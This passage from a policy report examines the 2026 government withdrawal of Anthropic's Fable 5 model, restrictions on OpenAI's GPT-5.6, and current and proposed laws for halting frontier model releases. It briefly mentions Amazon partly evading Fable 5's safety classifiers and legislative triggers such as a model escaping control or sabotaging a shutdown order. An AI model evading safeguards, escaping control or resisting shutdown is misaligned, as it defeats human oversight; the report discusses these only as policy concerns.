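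The government's own preparations may also explain the timing. An official told Axios on 12 June that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). The controls ended two days before the 2 July deadline that Executive Order 14409 gave departments to take their first steps on cyber defence. It matters a great deal to the next developer whether the classifier, the promises or these preparations were decisive, because a developer could supply the classifier and the promises but not the preparations.

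### Did hostility towards Anthropic play a part?

Some critics suspected the administration was punishing a company it disliked. The dispute over military use gave it a motive, and its officials spoke angrily about Anthropic. One official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said its conduct had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Sacks denied that the military dispute was the reason, according to a summary of his post by the blogger Manton Reece (2026). Reece thought the mistrust must have had some influence anyway.

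The government soon restricted OpenAI as well, which is the best evidence that it was not pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish called this decent evidence that the Fable 5 ban was not just about Anthropic. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both and largely agrees, but he expects Anthropic to face more suspicion than OpenAI.

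OpenAI still had an easier time, receiving a request instead of a threat of prosecution and keeping some customers throughout. The reasons for this may have been innocent. Its model was not yet on sale, so there was nothing to recall. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had also been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and a regulator can reasonably use a lighter method with a company that cooperates.

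The comparison is also weaker than it looks because officials restricted OpenAI second. By then they had faced two weeks of accusations that they were targeting Anthropic, which gave them a reason to restrict another company whatever they thought of the danger. The treatment of OpenAI makes it unlikely that hostility alone caused the Fable 5 order, but hostility may still have made the order harsher.

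Altman has also confirmed that OpenAI and the administration are discussing a possible government stake in the company. A government that owned part of one developer would profit from approving its models and delaying its rivals', so it would have a conflict of interest similar to the one that makes developers poor judges of their own products.

### Licensing without a licensing law

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) quotes one person who said the order that took Fable 5 off the market amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not dare to defy the White House. OpenAI's response to the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later supports this view, since it disagreed with them in public but accepted them as the fastest way to a broad release.

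Officials can argue that the danger justified the restriction. Three days after a powerful model's release, they learned of a hole in its safeguards, while many government systems were still unprepared. They could restore access at any time because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled. They also say they first asked for a voluntary pause. These points make a strong case for a brief suspension, but they do not explain why Lutnick gave Anthropic no details of the concern.

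Anthropic's main objection was that every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses, so a standard that withdrew models for having one would halt nearly all new releases. The company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process. OpenAI objected that limited access keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems. Both companies earn money from wide release, but independent experts made a similar argument. Dozens of security specialists signed a letter against the ban, and Axios quotes the security researcher Katie Moussouris as saying that models need to help defenders in exactly the way Fable 5 had.

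Some of the sharpest critics wanted licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but that this restriction was the worst version of it. There were no formal tests or agreed threshold, and the decision came after customers had begun to rely on the product. Mowshowitz also objects to secret, case-by-case decisions. He thinks the first few weeks of review do little harm, because companies have other work to finish before a launch. He puts the American lead over Chinese developers at about nine months, so a two-month review would leave publicly available American models about seven months ahead.

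Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was among the opponents of licensing. He predicted that the administration's closed-door arrangement would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Opponents have a good argument, because the government disclaimed any new licensing power on 2 June and required a licence ten days later. An agency with a formal power to refuse models might use it just as freely.

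Officials restricted Fable 5 under an existing export law. Refusing to pass an AI law would leave the government's power under that law in place, with its broad wording and focus on foreigners. People who want less interference would still need Congress to pass a law narrowing the export power.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August and discussed it with leading companies on 4 August, but did not publish the text. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that companies had not seen the details before the meeting. The two reports could both be correct if the final version differed from the draft.

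People briefed on the framework described parts of it to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies would review the models together. Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to correct a fault in training.

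When the threshold is defined by the state of the art, a new model that only matches the most capable model of August could escape review the following spring, because those abilities may be ordinary by then. It would be just as useful to an attacker unless defenders had repaired their systems in the meantime. A threshold set at a fixed level of hacking skill would avoid this problem, as long as officials updated it when defences improved.

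The framework also limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days and requires detailed logs. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) takes this to mean that the developer's own staff could not freely use the model. If so, the review would cover some of the internal use that a rule on public release misses. But the executive order also calls for protection against insider risks when the government has access to a model, so the limit may be meant partly for government officials.

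A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). As of 10 September, the White House still had not done so (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials followed the framework for models released after August.

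### Judging the process

A fair process for restricting a product needs a threshold that companies know in advance, reasons they can respond to, a scope that fits the danger, a way to appeal, and the same treatment for similar cases.

| Criterion | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known threshold | None in public | "Mythos-like" ability | Classified test, key terms undefined |
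| Disclosed reasons | No details in the letter | Discussed with OpenAI | No known duty to publish reasons |
| Proportionate scope | Every user lost access | About 20 partners at first | Closed models, for up to 30 days |
| Route to appeal | Licence application and talks | Talks with senior officials | None reported |
| Equal treatment | Order after release | Request before release | Open-weight models left out |

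Keeping the threshold secret is partly justified, because developers could train models on published test questions and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the government. But the NSA could describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without help. OpenAI's results show why "Mythos-like" is too vague. Sol was competitive with an earlier version of Mythos on one test of exploiting flaws, but it did not produce a complete working attack on two web browsers, and OpenAI rated it below the company's critical level.

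The government explained its reasons better to OpenAI, which helps because a developer can fix a problem once it knows what the problem is. The public also needs at least an outline of the reasons. The House members asked which evaluations supported the Fable 5 order and whether the department had judged other models by the same standard. The department could say in an answer how serious it thought the bypass was without describing the technique.

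The scope of the Fable 5 order was its worst feature. Officials were worried about hacking, but people who used the model to draft letters or analyse data lost access too. As written, the order was also too narrow for the danger officials described, since an American criminal could exploit a bypass as easily as a foreign one. The government could have asked Anthropic to send every computer security request to an older model, as it already did with requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. This would have depended on the same classifiers Amazon had partly evaded, so it might have made sense only for a few days while testers checked them.

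Anthropic could apply for a licence, but on 18 June the House members were still asking who would decide, by what criteria and how soon. In practice, Anthropic's executives negotiated with cabinet members. A company valued at more than $900 billion can get such meetings, but a start-up probably can't. A deadline would have helped even without an independent appeal. If the order had lapsed after ten days unless officials renewed it with written reasons, they would have had to show what they had learned.

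Treatment is least equal for open-weight models, which the framework leaves out. It states that it does not restrict these models after release. That is realistic, but review before release matters most for models that nobody can recall. Nolan points out that the exclusion also covers the Chinese models that most worry US officials, though a voluntary American review would probably not reach those anyway. American companies that publish their weights are unsure whether they may submit a model for review. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models because they think the government has approved them, even though the government has not told anyone what its review requires.

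## Who can stop a release under current and proposed law?

The Fable 5 dispute showed that officials can take a model off the market without a law written for that purpose. The European Union and China have such laws, and members of the US Congress spent the second half of 2026 drafting their own. These regimes differ in what triggers action, who must prove what, who decides, what the decision-maker can order, and who reviews the order.

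To see how much the differences matter, suppose an outside evaluator reports a 2 percent chance that a finished model would, within a year of release, enable a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage. The developer thinks the chance is close to zero and wants to release the model next week.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not make developers of general-purpose models ask permission before release. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this group. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

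The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Office to a danger. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Act calls this a request, but a developer that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

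In the example, the AI Office could request the evaluator's report on the day it learned of the report. It would then have to build a case, because the Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an adverse decision, although the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. The Act sets no deadline for the investigation, so the developer could probably release the model next week and sell it for weeks or months before the Commission decides. The developer could also challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the decision would stand unless a court suspended it.

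By early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to establish how it will treat a disputed estimate like this.

### China

China comes closest to approval regulation. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials test the service and can withhold registration, so the process works much like licensing, although it is formally a filing. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

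The developer in the example would have to satisfy the officials, who would not need to prove that the 2 percent figure was right. If they remained unsure, the model would stay off the market. But the assessment mostly tests for forbidden content. Under a technical standard from 2024, testers ask the service at least 1,000 questions, and it passes if 90 percent of the answers are acceptable. That pass mark may be reasonable for offensive answers, but it would not stop a model that helped with cyberattacks one time in ten.

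The rules also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so the developer could keep using the model internally. A company that fails to get registration can in principle appeal or sue, but it will need the same regulator's approval for its next product.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have laws on frontier models, and none creates a power to stop a release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report on each new model that includes the results of their risk assessments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

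The evaluator's estimate would not count as an incident, because nothing has happened yet. The developer could release the model once it had summarised the assessment in its report. The state attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer lied or broke its own framework. That is a small sum for a frontier developer. A company that would lose $300 million by waiting three months, as in the earlier example, loses $1 million for about every seven hours of delay.

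SB 53 makes the promises in a developer's safety framework enforceable. If a developer has promised to hold back any model with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing such a model could break the law. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025. Its RAISE Act would have banned releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed SB 315. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the three laws share an approach that includes published frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

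### What Washington can do now

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The companies that signed it promised internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. On 3 December, officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates, as CNA (2026) reported:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
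- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

Under the accord, the evaluator could take the 2 percent estimate to the company's auditor or board, and the company would decide whether to release. If the release came before the end of December, the company might not have an auditor yet.

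The government's fastest tool is still an export-control letter like the one that took Fable 5 off the market in June. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, calls the powers the government has relied on "potentially legally questionable" and objects that they give the affected company no due process. It wants Congress to replace them as soon as possible.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed replacement is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a bill on catastrophic risk by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they released a 269-page draft on many areas of AI policy in June 2026, then split it into 11 bills for different committees, including this one.

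The proposal would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon (including a cyber weapon), committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

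Whether the secretary could act on the 2 percent estimate depends largely on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, that definition requires the risk to exist now but allows the attack to be a year away. The secretary could then act if 2 percent is "material", which the bill doesn't define. The developer would argue for the ordinary meaning of imminent, which requires the attack itself to be close. An estimate spread over a whole year would probably fail that test.

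Under the bill's second test, outside evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is close to the break-even formula. Suppose users gain $20 million a day from the model, or $7.3 billion a year. The model would easily pass if it carried a 2 percent chance of a $1 billion attack, which is an average loss of $20 million, but it would fail if the attack would cost $500 billion, which raises the average loss to $10 billion.

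The secretary's emergency power, as written, includes no such weighing of benefits, so the secretary could suspend the model in either case. Without a minimum probability or any weighing of benefits, even a $1 billion threshold could justify suspending a model that does far more good than harm.

A developer could not easily defend itself by pointing to rival models. The bill excludes only information that people can already find in a similar form somewhere other than a foundation model. Anthropic's argument in June that eight other models could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5 would not fit this exclusion.

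### How fast an order could come, and how long it could last

The largest developers would have to hire an evaluator licensed by a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security. The evaluator would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften them first. If the evaluator found that a model failed the benefit test in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

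The secretary could then issue a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there was no time for that, the order could come first.

| Days after the developer receives the order | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Latest day for a decision, if the developer waited until day 10 to ask |
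| 45 | The order lapses unless the secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary renews it on a new finding |

At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase, but in federal contracting it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. A licensed evaluator's report could meet that standard even if the developer's experts were just as convincing. The burden of proof is formally on the government, but the developer would probably lose a close case. The secretary would also choose the hearing officer.

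Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 19 days, so a similar one under this bill could end before a judge considered the evidence. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The model would stay suspended during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

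The bill would correct several faults in the June restrictions. Each order would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order. The secretary could limit an order to certain users or uses, such as blocking hacking requests while still allowing letter-writing. Congress would receive a copy within three days, and the secretary would have to publish final orders with sensitive details removed.

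No other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could not use export law for that purpose. But officials could still give another reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign army, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

### The gaps in the bill

If the evaluator decided that the 2 percent risk was unacceptable but not imminent, the government could do little. The developer would have two weeks to tell the evaluator what it planned to do about the problem, and the evaluator would give its opinion a week later. A developer that failed to answer could be fined up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for answering and rejecting the advice. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to press companies to close such gaps early,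 "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

The duty to hire an evaluator applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A smaller company could build an equally dangerous model, and nobody would have to warn the secretary. The emergency power would still cover that company if its model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The under secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it, which would be a problem if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

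The rules for evaluators are better than those in many industries. An evaluator could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be poorly protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair. This gives evaluators a good reason to report a 2 percent risk. However, the developer would still choose the evaluator, whereas random assignment was part of what worked in Gujarat.

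### Status of the bill

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

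Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump's signature.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was showing members of Congress its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

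CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how the bill would work. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model. No other part of the government could suspend it.

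In the example, the developer could release the model next week unless the department persuaded a judge to stop it first. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours, but they need a reason to believe the government will probably win, and a disagreement between two experts about a 2 percent risk might not be enough. The FRONTIER Act would keep a disputed model off the market while officials and the developer argued, whereas Anthropic's draft would let the developer sell it in the meantime.

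The better default depends on how much damage an attack could do. With benefits of $20 million a day and a 2 percent chance of an attack spread evenly over a year, each day on sale is worthwhile unless the attack would do more than $365 billion in damage. Holding a court hearing before stopping sales would therefore be reasonable for most attacks that meet the $1 billion threshold. It would work poorly for an open-weight model, because people would have copied the model before the judge issued an order.

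Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* points out that the thresholds are high and that the company would be subject to its own rules. Anthropic has a particular interest in the clause that gives only one department and a judge the power to block a release, since an export-control letter forced it to switch off its best models in June. The clause would also protect any other developer the government dislikes, so Anthropic's interest does not make it wrong.

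Anthropic replied that the draft puts into law a framework it had promoted since June. A spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described it as an early, private draft.

### Other proposals in Congress

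On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties, and create a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text, and whether the emergency authority could cover a 2 percent risk will depend on how they define "immediate".

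The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the power to the secretary of homeland security. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the secretary could act after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging an order to shut down, or unintended conduct that caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill has a lower damage threshold than the FRONTIER Act, but the secretary could not act on the 2 percent estimate alone, because it is a forecast. The bill's most useful feature is the requirement to keep a working way to shut the model down, since a shutdown order cannot succeed without one.

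A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer to requiring approval before release. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the programme would have to start within 90 days of the bill becoming law. But the department would test models to inform later policy, so a developer that took part could release the model in the example even after a bad result. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have also drafted a bill on catastrophic risks.

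### Which rule wins when the evidence is disputed

| Regime | What triggers action | Who must prove what | Who decides | What they can order | Who reviews it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | A breach of duties, or concern about a systemic risk | The developer must assess and reduce risks, and the Commission must justify its demands | European Commission | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal, recall, fines | EU courts |
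| China's registration rules | An application to offer a service to the public | The developer must satisfy officials | Cyberspace Administration | Refusal or suspension | Officials, then courts in principle |
| California's SB 53 | A missing or false report, or a broken framework | The state must prove a violation | Attorney general and courts | Fines | State courts |
| White House accord | None in law | Nobody | The company | Nothing | The company's board |
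| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | The government must show adequate evidence | Secretary of commerce | Suspension or restriction, including of internal use | Department hearing, then federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk from three sources | The government must persuade a judge | Federal judge | A halt to the model | Appeal court |

Only China keeps a model off the market from the start while a dispute is unresolved. Everywhere else, the developer may release it unless someone intervenes, and most of the American proposals allow intervention only in emergencies. None of them would require a routine review in which the developer must show that its model is safe enough. If a 2 percent risk is too high but not an emergency, these proposals leave the decision to the developer.

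### Should states keep their own rules?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The Act would also prevent states from requiring their own approval before release on grounds of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws too, but the SAFE AI outline and Trahan's revised bill would let states adopt stricter laws.

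One national rule has advantages. A developer would file one incident report instead of several, and a model released in Ohio reaches California anyway. But states would lose the power to fill the gap if the federal government chose not to act. Medicare's refusal to pay for Aduhelm showed how useful a second decision-maker can be when the first is too lenient. Letting states keep stricter disclosure rules would preserve some of that benefit and add little work, since a developer can send the same report to several offices. It would also be much easier to defend than fifty separate licensing systems.

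### What the US Constitution allows

Congress may let an agency make rules if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a standard the Supreme Court set in 1928. The court has struck down laws for failing this test only in 1935, and it has accepted instructions as broad as regulating in the public interest. A law with thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage should meet this standard easily.

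The major questions doctrine is a greater legal risk for officials who act without a new law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. The Court used similar reasoning in 2000, when it ruled that the FDA could not regulate tobacco under its power over drugs and medical devices. An agency that tried to license all frontier models under an old export or consumer law would face the same objection. The government could reply that courts usually give the executive more freedom in national security. A statute that plainly creates a licensing power would largely avoid the problem.

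Courts would also interpret that statute for themselves, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law since *Loper Bright* (2024). A judge would therefore decide whether "imminent" describes the risk or the attack, though Congress could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence to the bill.

Free speech is the least settled issue. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that requiring a licence to export encryption source code unlawfully restrained speech before publication. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In 2025, at an early stage of the Character Technologies case, the judge was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has stressed the free-speech questions in AI bills, particularly since the government forced Fable 5 offline without a public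 explanation.

A law that regulates what a model can do, and not the ideas it expresses, is easiest to defend against a free-speech challenge when the model runs on its developer's servers and carries out tasks. It is harder to defend when applied to open weights, because publishing a file looks more like publishing a book.

If courts treated a release as protected speech, the procedure for blocking it would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court quickly and prove its case there. Anthropic's draft roughly follows this pattern, but the FRONTIER Act does not, because a model could stay off the market for 45 days before an ordinary court review. Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by letting a judge review a provisional order within, say, ten days, which would also help a developer whose model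 the secretary had suspended by mistake.

Disclosure laws are less vulnerable to free speech challenges, but courts can still block them. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and other disputed content, because it forced them to speak about controversial subjects. A duty to report test results and security incidents is easier to defend, since companies would be reporting facts about a product.
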